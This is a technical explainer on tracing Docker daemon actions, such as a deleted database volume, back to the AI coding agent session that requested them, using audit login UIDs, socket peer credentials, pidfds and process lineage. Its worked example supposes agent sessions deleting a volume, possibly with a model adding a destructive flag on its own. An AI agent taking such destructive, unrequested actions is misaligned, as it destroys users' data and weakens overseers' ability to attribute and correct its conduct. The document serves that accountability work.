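# Tracing a daemon's actions to the AI agent session that requested them

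## Why a daemon's log does not name the agent session

A daemon is a program that runs in the background and carries out requests from other programs. It usually starts with the machine and runs for weeks, and the programs that send it requests did not start it. Many developers' computers run the Docker daemon, which manages containers (programs that run in isolation, each with its own file system) and volumes (storage for data that has to outlive the containers using it, such as a database).

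AI coding agents use the Docker daemon much as developers do. A language model cannot run commands itself, so a harness, such as Claude Code or Codex, runs the model in a loop, executes the commands it produces and feeds the output back to it. An agent session is one run of an agent on one task or conversation, and the harness gives each session an identifier. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, a session can span many exchanges with the user, each with its own run identifier (Gruber and Hilgert, 2026, *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*).

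To delete a volume during a session, the harness starts a short `docker` command that sends a request to the daemon, which then deletes the volume. The daemon's log usually does not identify the session behind the deletion. The operating system has no object that corresponds to an agent session, so its logs have no field for one. The daemon is also not a descendant of the harness.

Descent matters because Linux passes information about a process to its children. A new process begins when an existing process copies itself (fork), and the copy usually then loads a different program (exec). Each new process therefore has a parent, and its chain of parents is its process lineage. The lineage of the `docker` command, which is the client process, leads through a shell to the harness and then to the developer's login. The client often runs for less than a second. It reaches the daemon through a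 Unix socket, a connection point that looks like a file and lets two processes on one machine exchange data. The daemon has its own lineage, which leads to the first process on the machine without passing through the harness.

### Two sessions and one volume

Suppose a developer with user ID (UID) 1000 has two agent sessions, A and B, working on an online shop. Session A is resetting the project and runs `docker compose down -v`. Within half a second, session B, which is clearing disk space, runs `docker volume rm shop_pgdata`. Each command sends the Docker daemon a request to delete the volume shop_pgdata, which holds the shop's database. One of the two requests deletes it, and the developer finds the database gone the next morning.

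The commands differ in ways that affect the evidence. By default, the `down` command in Compose, Docker's tool for projects made of several containers, removes containers and networks but keeps volumes like this one, according to Docker's documentation. The `-v` in session A's command told Compose to remove the volumes too. In Compose 2.32.4, the code for `down`, in *down.go*, stops and removes the containers, then sends a delete request for each volume with the `force` option on. The order matters because Docker's manual page warns that a volume can't be removed while a container is using it (Docker, 2026).

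If the database container stops almost at once, both delete requests arrive within the same half second. Bump.sh's *Remove a volume*, a hosted copy of Docker's API reference, lists the daemon's possible responses: 204 if the volume was removed, 404 if no such volume exists and 409 if the volume is in use. The response each session gets depends on the order of events.

| Sequence | Response to A (with force) | Response to B (without force) |
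|---|---|---|
| B's request arrives while the container still exists; A's request then deletes the volume | success | 409, in use |
| The container goes, A's request deletes the volume, B's request arrives | success | 404, no such volume |
| The container goes, B's request deletes the volume, A's request arrives | success | 204, removed |

Session A receives a success result in every row. According to a comment in Docker's source code, forcing the removal of a volume that does not exist returns no error. Docker's tests, which ran with cluster mode on, check for this behavior. Compose prints "Removed" whenever it receives no error, so session A's transcript looks the same whether A deleted the database or it was already gone.

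B's response is better evidence because B did not use force, so if B's command succeeded, B deleted the volume. If B had added `-f`, a success response would not show that either. Van Stijn (2017) changed the daemon so that forced removals once again report an error when a volume is in use, but left the other errors suppressed.

Searching the two transcripts for `shop_pgdata` can also mislead if the search covers only the commands. It will find B, whose command contains the volume's name, but miss A. Compose derives the name from the project, so in A's transcript it appears only in the progress lines that Compose prints.

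### The four links

The question "which session did it?" breaks into four links, and each needs evidence of its own.

| Link | Question in the example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Effect to request | Which delete request removed the volume? | The daemon's record of each request together with its result |
| Request to connection | Over which socket connection did that request arrive? | A connection identifier in the same record |
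| Connection to client process | Which process was at the other end? | Peer credentials, the process, user and group numbers that the kernel reports for the other end of a Unix socket |
| Client process to agent session | For which session did a harness start that process? | The process lineage, or a marker that the harness put on the process |

Docker's ordinary records supply little of this. The daemon publishes an event when a volume is removed, with fields for the type, the action and an "actor". The last label is misleading because, in Bump.sh's *Monitor events*, the actor is the object that the event concerns. An older copy of the daemon's code in the Fuchsia repository fills the field with the volume's identifier. Going by these sources, the event for the deletion of shop_pgdata lists the volume itself as the actor.

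System logs do not record the missing information by default. A common item on security checklists, Tenable's *1.1.3 Ensure auditing is configured for the Docker daemon*, adds an audit rule for the daemon, but the rule watches the program file `/usr/bin/dockerd`, and a request to a daemon that is already running need not touch that file. In the Docker forum thread *Where logged when run this command*, someone asks which user removed a container. The reply is that there is probably no way to tell unless people have to use `sudo`, the command for acting as administrator, which keeps its own log. The developer in the example can use Docker's socket directly, in which case `sudo` logs nothing. ATO Pathways describes an audit log for the control plane of Docker Enterprise, a commercial edition, that records the endpoint, the time, the response status and the requesting user, but such a log would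 still show the same user for A and B.

For each tool call, the OpenClaw harness writes the tool's name, a call identifier and the arguments to the session transcript, followed by the result with a timestamp. For shell commands, it may also add the exit code and duration, as Gruber and Hilgert found. Docker's events contain none of those identifiers. The transcript and Docker's events share a time and, for session B, a volume name that appears in the command.

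### The login UID and the audit session number

Linux's audit system, which logs security events, can trace an action back to a person through several layers of programs. It keeps a login UID for every process, which is the number of the user who originally logged in. Child processes inherit it. Ubuntu's manual page for *pam_loginuid*, the module that sets this number, reserves the module for entry points such as the login prompt, the SSH server and the scheduler cron. It warns against using the module in `sudo` or `su`, because that would replace the original user with the account they switched to. A developer who logs in as UID 1000 and becomes root through `sudo` therefore has UID 0 but keeps the login UID 1000. Audit records show the login UID as `auid`.

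The `ses` field next to it holds the audit session number, which the kernel assigns serially to each new login, according to the Linux kernel's *procfs-audit_loginuid* file. This number identifies a login session, not an agent session. If the developer logs in once and starts A and B in two tabs of the same terminal program, both inherit the same login UID and audit session number. If the developer starts them from two separate SSH logins, their audit session numbers differ, which could help to tell A from B. But if a harness runs several agent sessions within one login, they would all share the same number.

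Even where inheritance works perfectly, then, it leads to a user and a login. With Docker it does not get that far.

### The same file change through Podman and through Docker

In *Podman*, Walsh (2018), an engineer at Red Hat, showed where processes stop inheriting the login UID by comparing Docker with Podman, a program that runs containers without a daemon. Linux exposes the login UID in `/proc/self/loginuid`, and reading that file printed Walsh's UID, 3267, both with and without `sudo`.

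He then read the file from inside a container. The command `sudo podman run fedora cat /proc/self/loginuid` printed 3267. With `docker` in place of `podman`, it printed 4294967295. The audit system uses that value, 2³² − 1, to mean "unset". The first process on the machine has the same value.

In the second part of the demonstration, Walsh set the audit system to watch `/etc/shadow`, where Linux keeps password hashes. He then ran `touch` on it from a container with access to the host's files, once through Podman and once through Docker.

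| Field in the audit record | Podman | Docker |
|---|---|---|
| Command | touch | touch |
| UID | root | root |
| Login UID (`auid`) | dwalsh (3267) | unset (4294967295) |
| Audit session number (`ses`) | 3 | unset |

The login UIDs differ because the two containers descend from different processes, and the kernel copies the login UID from parent to child at each fork. Podman creates the container by fork and exec, so the container's process descends from the `podman` command, the shell and Walsh's login, and inherits the login UID 3267. The `docker` command also had the login UID 3267, but it only wrote a request to a socket. The daemon, a child of the machine's first process, read the request and created the container by its own fork, so the container inherited the daemon's unset login UID. The kernel has no rule for copying the login UID across a socket, and such a rule would be hard to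 write because one daemon may be working on requests from several clients at once.

Walsh concluded that if an attacker then deleted the Docker container, the system would have no trace of who had changed the file. That slightly overstates the case for his own test, because he ran the commands through `sudo`, which normally logs the user and the command. It is closer to the truth for someone with direct access to the socket. Walsh also says that nobody can reset the login UID. According to the Linux kernel's documentation, a process with the right privilege can reset it unless the administrator has made it immutable.

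The deleted volume is harder to trace than the changed file. With the file, Walsh could inspect the login UID of a container's process. Deleting a volume need not involve a new container, and the daemon itself can remove the files.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the test on a Docker release from 2025 or 2026. The cause remains, though, because the `docker` command still sends requests to a daemon that something else started. On a mailing list for the Linux audit system, Hasenack (2021), in *Current problematic cases with immutable loginuid*, made the same distinction three years after Walsh. Containers inherit the login UID if they start within a user's session, but not if they start through the Docker daemon, containerd (the lower-level daemon that runs Docker's containers) or any other daemon already running. A current installation in which the system starts the Docker daemon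 at boot should therefore give Walsh's result, and his one-line container command can check this on a particular machine.

For some years Red Hat shipped a patched Docker that looked up the client's login UID and logged it. Karasek (2017), in *Format of docker audit log is malformed*, complained about a record from this version that contains the field `auid` twice. The first value, 4294967295, is the daemon's, and the second, 1000, is that of the user who had asked to start a container. The daemon thus recorded the user's identity despite the gap that Walsh demonstrated on Docker a year later. It did not record the user's audit session number. The only session number in the record is the daemon's, which is unset. A similar record for shop_pgdata would show user 1000 whichever session had sent the request.

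The log also omits the user when the client is itself a background service. Paris (2015) reported log lines from the patched Docker in which the client was kubelet, the program that manages containers on a machine for Kubernetes. Its login UID was correctly unset, because nobody had logged in to start it. A log from Red Hat (2016) records a "remove" action requested by kubelet, with its process number (2154) but no login UID. A harness that the system starts as a service would also have no login UID.

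### Session, user, permission and blame

In the example, knowing that user 1000 deleted the volume doesn't help the developer, who is user 1000 and wants to know which session to correct. Permissions don't identify the session either, because both sessions could open the Docker socket, and Docker requires nothing more. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes permission from causation. It says that work on authenticated delegation addresses who may act, but that tracing who actually caused an outcome across a chain of agents remains a largely open problem.

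Assigning blame for a deleted volume requires facts that no daemon could log. Suppose session B's request deleted the volume, but could succeed only because session A had removed the database container a moment earlier. Both sessions then contributed to the loss. Nian and colleagues allow for such cases by replacing the chain of responsibility with a graph of which component influenced which. If session A deleted the volume instead, the developer may have told it to wipe the project, or the model may have added `-v` on its own.

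Gruber and Hilgert place questions like these in a final, interpretive stage of an investigation, which produces no new evidence. They sort actions into those the user directly instructed, those the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction, those the agent started by itself, and those that remain indeterminate. An investigator can sort the deletion of shop_pgdata this way only after establishing whose action it was.

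### Why a wrong name can be worse than "unknown"

A log that records who started the daemon instead of who sent the request can mislead more than a blank field, which at least shows that a further search is needed. Ghosh (2015), in *Capture information about the remote user connecting over socket in /run/docker*, asked Red Hat to log the user behind each connection to Docker, and in May 2016 a tester posted audit records from the new version and reported that it worked. In those records, the fields for the requesting user contain question marks. The fields for the daemon's own process contain login UID 0, audit session number 2110 and a terminal, which suggests that someone had started the daemon by hand from a root login. Any request to that daemon would produce a record with root's login UID and session 2110, whoever had sent it. The tester may well have been root, in which case the login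 UID was correct only by coincidence.

The damage from such an entry depends on how people act on it. If the entry for shop_pgdata is "unknown", A and B both stay in the candidate set, which is the set of sessions compatible with the evidence. The developer keeps both transcripts, checks the response that B received and may find out which session deleted the volume. If the entry is "A" but B deleted the volume, the developer stops looking. A loses permissions that it used properly, and B goes on deleting volumes to free disk space.

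A wrong name is also hard to notice afterwards because it looks like a correct one, whereas anyone can count the blanks in a log to see how incomplete it is. This is the argument for abstention, which means recording "unknown" when the evidence does not single out one session.

### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose a measure, attribution completeness, for how well a system's records support this kind of tracing. Each relevant action has a true responsibility chain, which runs from the immediate executor back to the person or system that started everything. The records allow an investigator to recover some stretch of that chain, counting from the executor's end. The measure is the share of actions for which that stretch is the whole chain:

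attribution completeness = (relevant actions with a fully recovered chain) ÷ (all relevant actions)

A related measure, attribution chain depth, is the average length of the recovered stretch of the chain. For example, a hypothetical log contains five actions, each with a true chain of four members: daemon, client process, agent session, and user.

| Action | What the records establish | Recovered length |
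|---|---|---|
| Delete volume shop_pgdata | daemon | 1 |
| Stop container shop-web | daemon, client process, session A, user 1000 | 4 |
| Start container test-db | daemon, client process, user 1000; no session | 2 |
| Remove network shop_default | daemon, client process, session A, user 1000 | 4 |
| Pull image postgres | daemon, client process | 2 |

Two of the five chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 2/5, or 40 percent. The average depth is 13/5, or 2.6. The row for test-db resembles the record from Red Hat's patched Docker in that the user is known but the chain breaks at the session. The measure does not count anything beyond that break. This strictness is useful for tracing agent sessions, because counting every action with a known user would give three out of five and make the log look better than it is.

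The percentage weights all actions equally, so a log could score 80 percent and still miss the one deletion that anybody asks about. The formula also requires the true chain. An operator can get it in a test by running known sessions, but nobody has it after a real incident. Finally, the formula assumes that whatever an investigator recovers is correct. If a logging tool wrote "session A, user 1000" on every row, an operator who only counted filled fields would get 100 percent. A test should therefore count wrong names separately from blanks.

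Later analysis can raise the figure only within limits. Nian and colleagues point out that a field cannot be reconstructed if no record contains it and nothing else preserves a trace of it. For shop_pgdata, the first missing link in the chain is the client process. The daemon could have obtained the client's process ID from the kernel, but only while the connection was open.

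## What a Unix socket tells the daemon about its peer

While a client is connected to a Unix socket, the daemon can use the system call `getsockopt` with the option `SO_PEERCRED` to get the process ID (PID), user ID and group ID of the process that opened the connection. These numbers come from the kernel, so the daemon does not have to rely on the client to report them truthfully. However, the process that opened the connection is not always the one where the request to delete the volume originated.

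### What the kernel saves, and when

A `docker` command reaches the daemon in four steps.

1. The daemon attaches a socket to a path such as `/run/docker.sock` and calls `listen`. The kernel saves the caller's process and credentials on this listening socket.
2. The client calls `connect`. The kernel creates a new socket for the daemon's end of the connection and saves the client's process and credentials on it. It also copies the details of the `listen` caller to the client's end.
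3. The daemon calls `accept` and receives the new socket.
4. The daemon calls `getsockopt` with `SO_PEERCRED`. The kernel converts the saved details into three numbers and returns them.

The code for these steps is in Brauner's *Merge patch series "net, pidfs"*, a 2025 change to this part of the kernel. The code records the process, not the thread, so the daemon can't distinguish two threads of the same process.

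The answer is fixed at step 2, so if the client later switches to another user, the query still returns the user who connected. Shaw (2025) warns of this in the documentation of *peercred*, a library that makes the query from Go, the language Docker is written in. The library's sample result is PID 2002, UID 1000 and GID 1000, and a Docker daemon that made the query would get the same three fields.

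A program can also create both ends of a connection with `socketpair` and give one end to a child process. The kernel saves the creator's details on both ends, so if the parent looks up its peer, it gets its own PID, even though the child is using the other end.

Clients can make the same query about the daemon, and they get the user and group it had when it called `listen`. Tikhonov (2023) came across a program that starts as root, calls `listen` and then switches to an ordinary user. A client that connects afterwards still gets user 0 and group 0. The manual page, *UNIX(7)*, mentions only `connect` and `socketpair`, which would suggest the ordinary user. The kernel developer Iwashima (2023), in *Re: UNIX(7)*, explained that the kernel cannot track who currently owns the other end, so it saves the owner at the time of the call. A second call to `listen` updates the saved details. Tikhonov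 proposed adding `listen` to the manual page.

### SCM_CREDENTIALS and SO_PEERSEC

`SO_PEERCRED` describes a connection, while `SCM_CREDENTIALS` lets the kernel deliver credentials with each message. Once the receiver turns this on, every message arrives with a PID, UID and GID. The sender may fill in these values; otherwise, the kernel supplies the sender's PID, real UID and real GID. According to *UNIX(7)*, the kernel checks what the sender fills in. An ordinary process must give its own PID and one of its own user and group IDs, but a privileged process may give others, so the receiver can trust these credentials only as far as it trusts the privileged programs on the machine.

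When one process opens a connection and another writes to it, `SO_PEERCRED` identifies the opener and `SCM_CREDENTIALS` identifies the writer. But Docker's protocol is HTTP, and an ordinary HTTP server reads only the byte stream and ignores credentials delivered alongside it. To use per-message credentials, a daemon would need its own code to read from the socket and match messages to HTTP requests.

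`SO_PEERSEC` returns a security label, by default that of the process that created the client's socket. Linux has supported `SO_PEERSEC` on connected stream sockets since version 2.6.2. On systems with SELinux, which is standard on Fedora and Red Hat, every process has a label such as `system_u:system_r:container_runtime_t:s0`, and the system's policy sets what each label may do. A label can distinguish a web server from a developer's shell, but two agent sessions that start the same way normally have the same label.

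| Mechanism | What the daemon gets | Whom it describes |
|---|---|---|
| `SO_PEERCRED` | PID, UID, GID | The process that connected, as it was then |
| `SCM_CREDENTIALS` | PID, UID, GID | The process that sent this message |
| `SO_PEERSEC` | Security label | By default, the process that created the client's socket |

### When the peer is not the requester

With a plain `docker volume rm` on Linux, the peer is the requester, because the command connects, sends one request and waits for the response. In several other common arrangements, the peer is a different process from the requester.

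The client may have exited before the daemon looks it up. `SO_PEERCRED` still works, because its three numbers come from the socket. But they are rarely enough, and the daemon has to read files under `/proc/PID` to find the parent process, command line or login UID. Those files disappear with the process. A client that waits for its response is usually still running if the daemon reads them before answering, but a harness that kills a command after a timeout can kill the client while the daemon is still working on the request.

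Worse, the PID may now belong to another process. Linux assigns PIDs in rising order and starts again from the low numbers when it reaches a limit, traditionally 32,768 and on many current 64-bit systems 4,194,304. A machine that starts 50 processes a second, as a busy build might, uses up the smaller range in about 11 minutes and the larger one in about 23 hours. If the client exits after the daemon reads PID 48230 from the socket, and a new process gets that PID, `/proc/48230` describes the wrong process and no error appears. A person reading a log the next day can mistake one process for another in the same way, unless the log includes each process's start time.

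A process can also become a different program without changing its PID. For example, a shell script can open a connection and then replace itself with another program through exec, which changes the command line.

A process can also use a connection that another process opened. A child process inherits its parent's open sockets, and a process can pass a socket to an unrelated one in an `SCM_RIGHTS` message. According to *UNIX(7)*, the receiver gets a reference to the same open connection. The kernel does not save new credentials when this happens, so if a helper opens a connection to Docker and passes it to session B's process, the daemon still gets the helper's credentials.

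A relay has a similar effect. Some developers put a filtering proxy in front of the Docker socket, and others reach a remote daemon through an SSH tunnel. In both cases the client connects to the relay, and the relay opens its own connection to the daemon. The daemon's peer is then the relay, so the daemon gets the same PID for every session that uses it. On a Mac, Docker Desktop runs the daemon in a Linux virtual machine and forwards requests into it. The Mac's PIDs don't identify processes inside that machine, so the daemon can at best identify the forwarding program.

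A Linux namespace gives a group of processes its own view of some part of the system. A container usually has its own PID namespace, so a process inside it can have one PID there and another on the host. Suppose a harness runs in a container that has access to the host's Docker socket. The harness may record its `docker` command as PID 57, while the daemon, outside the container, sees the same process as PID 48230. While the process is alive, the `NSpid` line in the host's `/proc/48230/status` lists both numbers. If the daemon is inside a PID namespace and the client is outside it, the client has no PID in the daemon's namespace, and the kernel returns 0.

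User namespaces do the same to UIDs. In Docker's rootless mode, the daemon runs in a user namespace where the developer's UID 1000 appears as 0, so it would see an ordinary `docker` command from the developer as coming from root. A UID with no counterpart in the namespace usually shows up as 65534, the UID for "nobody".

On many Linux systems, the system manager systemd opens the daemon's socket and passes it on when the daemon starts. An Ubuntu log line in Karasek's bug report shows this arrangement. Its hexadecimal command line decodes to `/usr/bin/dockerd -H fd://`, where `fd://` means a socket that the daemon has received from its parent. This doesn't affect what the daemon sees about its clients, because those details come from `connect`. But unless the daemon calls `listen` again, a client that looks up its peer will see systemd (PID 1) instead of the daemon, so records from the two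 ends will not match.

### How a pidfd removes the reuse error

A pidfd is a handle to one particular process. If that process exits and another process gets its PID, the pidfd still refers to the original. Since Linux 5.3, a program can turn a PID into a pidfd with `pidfd_open`. A daemon that does this may still get a handle to the wrong process, because the PID may be reassigned after the daemon reads it from the socket and before it calls `pidfd_open`.

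*Add SCM_PIDFD and SO_PEERPIDFD* (Mikhalitsyn, 2023) closed the gap by letting the daemon request a pidfd directly. With `SO_PEERPIDFD`, the kernel creates the pidfd from the process it saved at `connect`, so the daemon doesn't need to look up the process by PID. `SCM_PIDFD` provides a pidfd for the sender of an individual message.

A reviewer, Eric Dumazet, asked why clients couldn't send their own pidfd through the socket. They could, but the daemon would then have to check that the handle referred to its peer, for example by comparing the PID behind it with the one in `SCM_CREDENTIALS`. Lennart Poettering, the developer of systemd, called that solvable but ugly. He objected more to having to change every client of every such service. With the new options, only the receiving side has to change, which for Docker would be the daemon.

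In a careful lookup, the daemon gets the pidfd, reads what it needs from `/proc/PID`, and then uses the pidfd to check that the process is still alive. If it is, its PID cannot have been reassigned in the meantime, so the files described the right process. If it has exited, the daemon discards what it read.

The handle does not help in the other cases. If the peer is a relay, the daemon gets a reliable handle to the relay. If a helper opened the connection and then handed it to another process, the handle still refers to the helper.

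### What remains of a peer that has exited

When a process exits, the kernel keeps a small entry for it until the parent reaps it by collecting its exit status. At first, the result of `SO_PEERPIDFD` depended on when this happened. The call failed with `EINVAL` if the parent had already reaped the client, but if the parent reaped it just after the call, the daemon had a valid handle to a process that no longer existed. Rheinsberg, in *net/unix*, had meanwhile given sockets that do not support the query a separate error, `ENODATA`, so that a daemon could distinguish an unsupported socket from a client that had already been reaped.

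Two later changes help when the client has already exited. Linux 6.15 lets a program read some information about a process through its pidfd after the process has exited, as Torvalds noted in *Merge tag 'vfs-6.15-rc1.pidfs'*. According to Brauner's *Merge patch series "pidfs"*, that information is the exit code and the number of the process's cgroup, a group of processes that children join by default. The change was made for systemd's log service, which often receives messages from processes that exit before it can inspect them. Brauner (2025), in *net, pidfs: enable handing out pidfds for reaped sk->sk_peer_pid*, then had the kernel prepare the pidfd when the client connects, so that `SO_PEERPIDFD` also works for a client that has exited.

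| Linux version | Addition |
|---|---|
| 5.3 | `pidfd_open` turns a PID into a handle |
| 6.5 | `SO_PEERPIDFD` and `SCM_PIDFD` |
| 6.15 | Exit code and cgroup number remain readable after reaping |
| 6.16 | `SO_PEERPIDFD` also works for a client that has been reaped |
| 6.17 | `SCM_PIDFD` does too |

LWN, a news site about Linux development, reported the 6.5 additions, and the merge notes in *Commit graph* cover 6.17. *fanotify: allow reporting pidfds for reaped tasks* (AnonymeMeow, 2026) proposes the same change for fanotify, which reports file accesses. Many machines run older kernels. Ubuntu 24.04, for example, shipped with Linux 6.8, which has `SO_PEERPIDFD` but returns an error if the client has been reaped.

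On Linux 6.16 or later, a daemon that checks its peer after the process has been reaped can still get the UID, GID and old PID from `SO_PEERCRED`, and the exit code and cgroup number from the pidfd. It cannot get the command line, the parent or the login UID. A test in Brauner's patch series confirms that the pidfd of a reaped process no longer supplies credentials.

### macOS and Windows

On macOS, a daemon can request an audit token for the peer of a Unix socket. The token contains the user IDs, the PID, an audit session number and a version number for the PID. The version changes when a new process reuses the PID, so a recorded token identifies the peer more reliably than the PID alone.

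Docker on Windows listens on a named pipe. The server can get the client's PID from Windows, or it can briefly impersonate the client, meaning it takes on the client's security identity, to read the user and logon session. Windows also reuses PIDs, but not while a program still holds a handle to the old process. Neither Unix sockets nor named pipes have a field for an agent session.

### Red Hat's patched Docker

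Between 2015 and 2018, Red Hat's version of Docker put most of this into practice. The work began on the mailing list of Project Atomic, Red Hat's effort to build a system for running containers. Pavel Odvody, a Red Hat engineer, proposed that the `docker` command add the user's UID to each request as an HTTP header. A colleague, Colin Walters, replied that the daemon should use `SO_PEERCRED` because a header could be forged. Odvody thought an SELinux policy would prevent forgery, but he saw another advantage in asking the kernel, since it would also work for other programs that talk to the socket directly.

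Odvody's first version logged the client's PID, UID and GID. Daniel Walsh asked for the login UID instead, so Odvody had the daemon look it up in `/proc/PID/loginuid`. Project Atomic's *Re: We are working on Roles Based Access Control for docker* (2015) includes his results for four commands.

| Logged in as | Command | UID from the socket | Login UID |
|---|---|---|---|
| root | `docker version` | 0 | 0 |
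| root | `sudo -u nginx docker version` | 990 | 0 |
| fedora (1000) | `sudo docker version` | 0 | 1000 |
| fedora (1000) | `docker version` | 1000 | 1000 |

The second and third rows show why Walsh wanted the change. In both, `sudo` had altered the UID at the socket but not the login UID. But the kernel saved the UID at `connect`, whereas the daemon read the login UID afterwards, from a path that contains the process number. *Doesn't build on 32 bit* (Walters, 2015) includes a fragment of the later code, which first checks that the socket still has a peer and then reads the login UID. If the client exits between these two steps, the daemon gets an error or, if another process has taken the number, that process's login UID. `SO_PEERPIDFD`, which would have prevented the second outcome, was not added until eight years later.

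Getting at the socket was awkward as well. Go's HTTP library does not hand the connection to the code that processes a request, so Odvody used reflection, a way for a program to inspect the internals of its own data. This broke easily. Abbott (2016), in *Failed to get pwuid struct*, collected messages from Docker 1.10 such as "ResponseWriter does not contain a field named conn", followed by a complaint that the daemon was unable to read the peer credentials. After a repair at the end of May 2016, the log again contained lines like this one:

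`{Action=version, Username=amurdaca, LoginUID=27212, PID=27923}`

The volume of such lines was also a problem. Paris (2015), in *docker spam about loginuid and pwuid*, counted about 75,000 messages (10 megabytes) an hour on a machine where Kubernetes kept polling Docker for its status. Walters suggested not logging background services at all. Walsh objected that an administrator could then act through a service without being recorded, and instead limited the audit records to start, stop, create and remove actions.

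The lines often omitted what a person would most want to know. Myllynen (2017), in *Sanitize Docker Logging*, quoted several from a machine where he had tried a few basic operations:

`{Action=remove, Username=root, LoginUID=0, PID=42750}`

The line identifies the client but not what was removed. Of the four links, it supports the one from connection to client process but not the one from effect to request. Myllynen wanted fewer such lines and called them completely unhelpful. Red Hat closed his request in 2019 without acting on it because Red Hat Enterprise Linux 8 no longer included Docker.

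### One audit record, field by field

The patched Docker also wrote to the system's audit log. The record that Karasek complained about came from `docker run --rm centos sleep 1`. The kernel wrote the beginning, which describes the process that submitted the record, in this case the daemon. Docker's patch wrote the middle, and the audit library added the end, which also describes the daemon.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
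|---|---|---|
| `type` | VIRT_CONTROL | An action on a virtual machine or container |
| `msg=audit(…)` | 1506438193.448:1155 | Time (26 September 2017, 17:03:13 in central Europe) and serial number |
| `pid`, `uid` | 1182, 0 | The daemon, running as root |
| `auid`, `ses` | 4294967295, 4294967295 | The daemon's login UID and audit session number, both unset |
| `subj` | …`container_runtime_t`… | The daemon's SELinux label |
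| `reason`, `op` | api, start | A request through Docker's interface to start a container |
| `hostname` | b73554cf14b9 | The container's ID |
| `vm`, `vm-pid` | centos:7, 0 | The image, and no container process yet |
| `user`, `auid` | origin, 1000 | The client's login name and login UID |
| `exe` | sleep | The program to run in the container |
| `exe` | /usr/bin/dockerd-current | The daemon's program file |
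| `hostname`, `addr`, `terminal` | ?, ?, ? | No remote host, address or terminal for the daemon |
| `res` | success | The result |

The field names `auid`, `exe` and `hostname` each occur twice. A person can tell the duplicates apart by position, but software often can't. When Karasek converted the record to JSON, all the fields ended up in one object. Many JSON parsers keep only the last of two values with the same name. Such a parser would keep login UID 1000 from the client, `/usr/bin/dockerd-current` from the daemon and a question mark for the host name. The output would suggest that user 1000 had run the daemon, and the container's ID would be lost. A parser that keeps the first value would lose the client's login UID instead. Karasek asked for a format that put the daemon's fields in one group and the client's login UID in another, under the name `sauid`.

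The question mark had another cause in some versions. In Docker 1.12.6 on Red Hat's system, both `hostname` fields were always empty, so the record did not identify the container. Tom Sweeney, a Red Hat engineer, found in January 2018 that the audit code started before the daemon had given it access to the list of containers, so every lookup failed. His fix filled in the field, and the release note also mentions a new one, `ctr_id_short`, for the short form of the container's ID.

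The audit record omits the client's PID, although the daemon had it and wrote it to its ordinary log, in lines like the ones above. To find the client process behind an audit record, an investigator would have had to match the two logs by time and action. The finished record comes close to what Walsh asked for when the project began, which was a message that dwalsh had created a privileged container named foobar with certain options.

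### What Docker records about its callers today

The general version of Docker records less about the caller than Red Hat's did. Its request-logging code, in Debian's *debug.go* from Docker 28.5.2, runs only at the debug level, which is off by default. It logs the HTTP method, the address requested and the variables in that address. If the request is a POST with a small JSON body, it also logs the body, with passwords and other secrets masked. If the request fails, a second entry repeats these fields and adds the error and status code. Neither entry has a field for a PID, a UID or a login UID.

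Docker events identify only the object concerned, and a sample in Docker's *system_events.md* has no field for the caller. According to Docker's documentation, `docker events` can filter by object type or by a particular volume, but not by user or process.

Docker can pass some requests to an authorization plugin, a separate program that allows or refuses them and could keep its own log. A 2016 change in Moby, the open-source project behind Docker, gave these plugins the name in the client's certificate. This works for clients that connect over a network using TLS and their own certificate. A client on the local Unix socket presents no certificate, so the plugin receives no user name.

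Docker has since reached version 29, and its *release notes* date 29.10.0 to 16 November 2026. Anyone running it can check what it logs by turning on debug logging and sending one request.

### The two peers in the volume example

Debug logging would have helped with shop_pgdata, even though it doesn't identify callers. Session A's request used the `force` option, which is part of the URL, so the log would contain one DELETE request for the volume with `force=1` and one without. The one without is B's. If it had failed, a second entry would follow, so the log would be enough to settle the question, as is the response in B's transcript. If both sessions had run `docker volume rm shop_pgdata`, the two requests would have looked the same.

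A daemon that also recorded its peers would not depend on that accident. With made-up process numbers, its log might contain the following.

| | Session A | Session B |
|---|---|---|
| UID, GID | 1000, 1000 | 1000, 1000 |
| Login UID | 1000 | 1000 |
| SELinux label | unconfined | unconfined |
| PID | 48217 | 48230 |

Only the last row differs. Even the group number doesn't help, because `SO_PEERCRED` returns the client's primary group, not the supplementary `docker` group that usually gives a developer access to the socket.

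The process numbers differ because each session started its own command. The last row would match too if both sessions ran inside a single harness process that sent its requests to Docker directly through a library. Because the numbers differ in the example, a log that also linked each request to its peer would let the developer see that, say, process 48230 had deleted the volume. But that process has exited by the next morning, and the developer can trace its number to session B only if something recorded, while the command was running, which session had started it.

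## From the client process to the agent session

Suppose the Docker daemon has a pidfd for process 48230, the `docker` command that session B started, and the command is still waiting for its response. The daemon can look up three markers that may connect this process to session B: its lineage, its cgroup and its environment variables, the named text values a program receives when it starts. Every Linux process has a parent and a cgroup, but a variable containing the session identifier exists only if the harness set one.

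| | Lineage | Cgroup | Environment variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it | The kernel, at each fork | systemd, a container runtime or another launcher | The harness, when it runs a command |
| What a child inherits | The process that forked it becomes its parent | The parent's cgroup at the time of the fork | A copy of the parent's variables, unless the parent passes different ones at exec |
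| Who can change it | The kernel, which assigns a new parent when the old one exits | Anyone with write permission for the cgroups involved | Any process, for the programs it starts |
| When it disappears | Link by link, as ancestors exit | When someone removes the empty cgroup, though its number can outlast it | When the process exits |

The request itself contains none of these markers, so the daemon or a separate monitoring program has to read them before the client exits.

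### Ancestry up to the harness

Linux lists the parent of each process in `/proc/PID/status`, so a program can follow the chain upwards one process at a time. With made-up numbers, session B's chain might look like this:

`docker` (48230) → `bash` (48226) → harness (47320) → `zsh` (46102) → terminal

Session A's chain is one process longer because `docker compose` runs Compose as a separate program. Process 48217, which connected to the daemon, is Compose, and its parent is `docker`.

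PID reuse can cause an error at every step, because any parent in the chain can exit before the daemon opens that parent's files. The kernel can now report a process's parent through the process's pidfd, and UAPI Group's *Kernel Features*, a wish list kept by developers of low-level Linux software, marks this item as finished. However, the kernel still identifies the parent only as a PID, which could also be reused. Comparing start times catches many of the remaining mistakes, because a parent can't have started after its child.

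The chain also breaks if a process in the middle exits. If B had run its `docker` command in the background and the shell had exited before the command finished, the kernel would have given the command a new parent, usually the developer's systemd process or the first process on the machine. The chain would then no longer include the harness.

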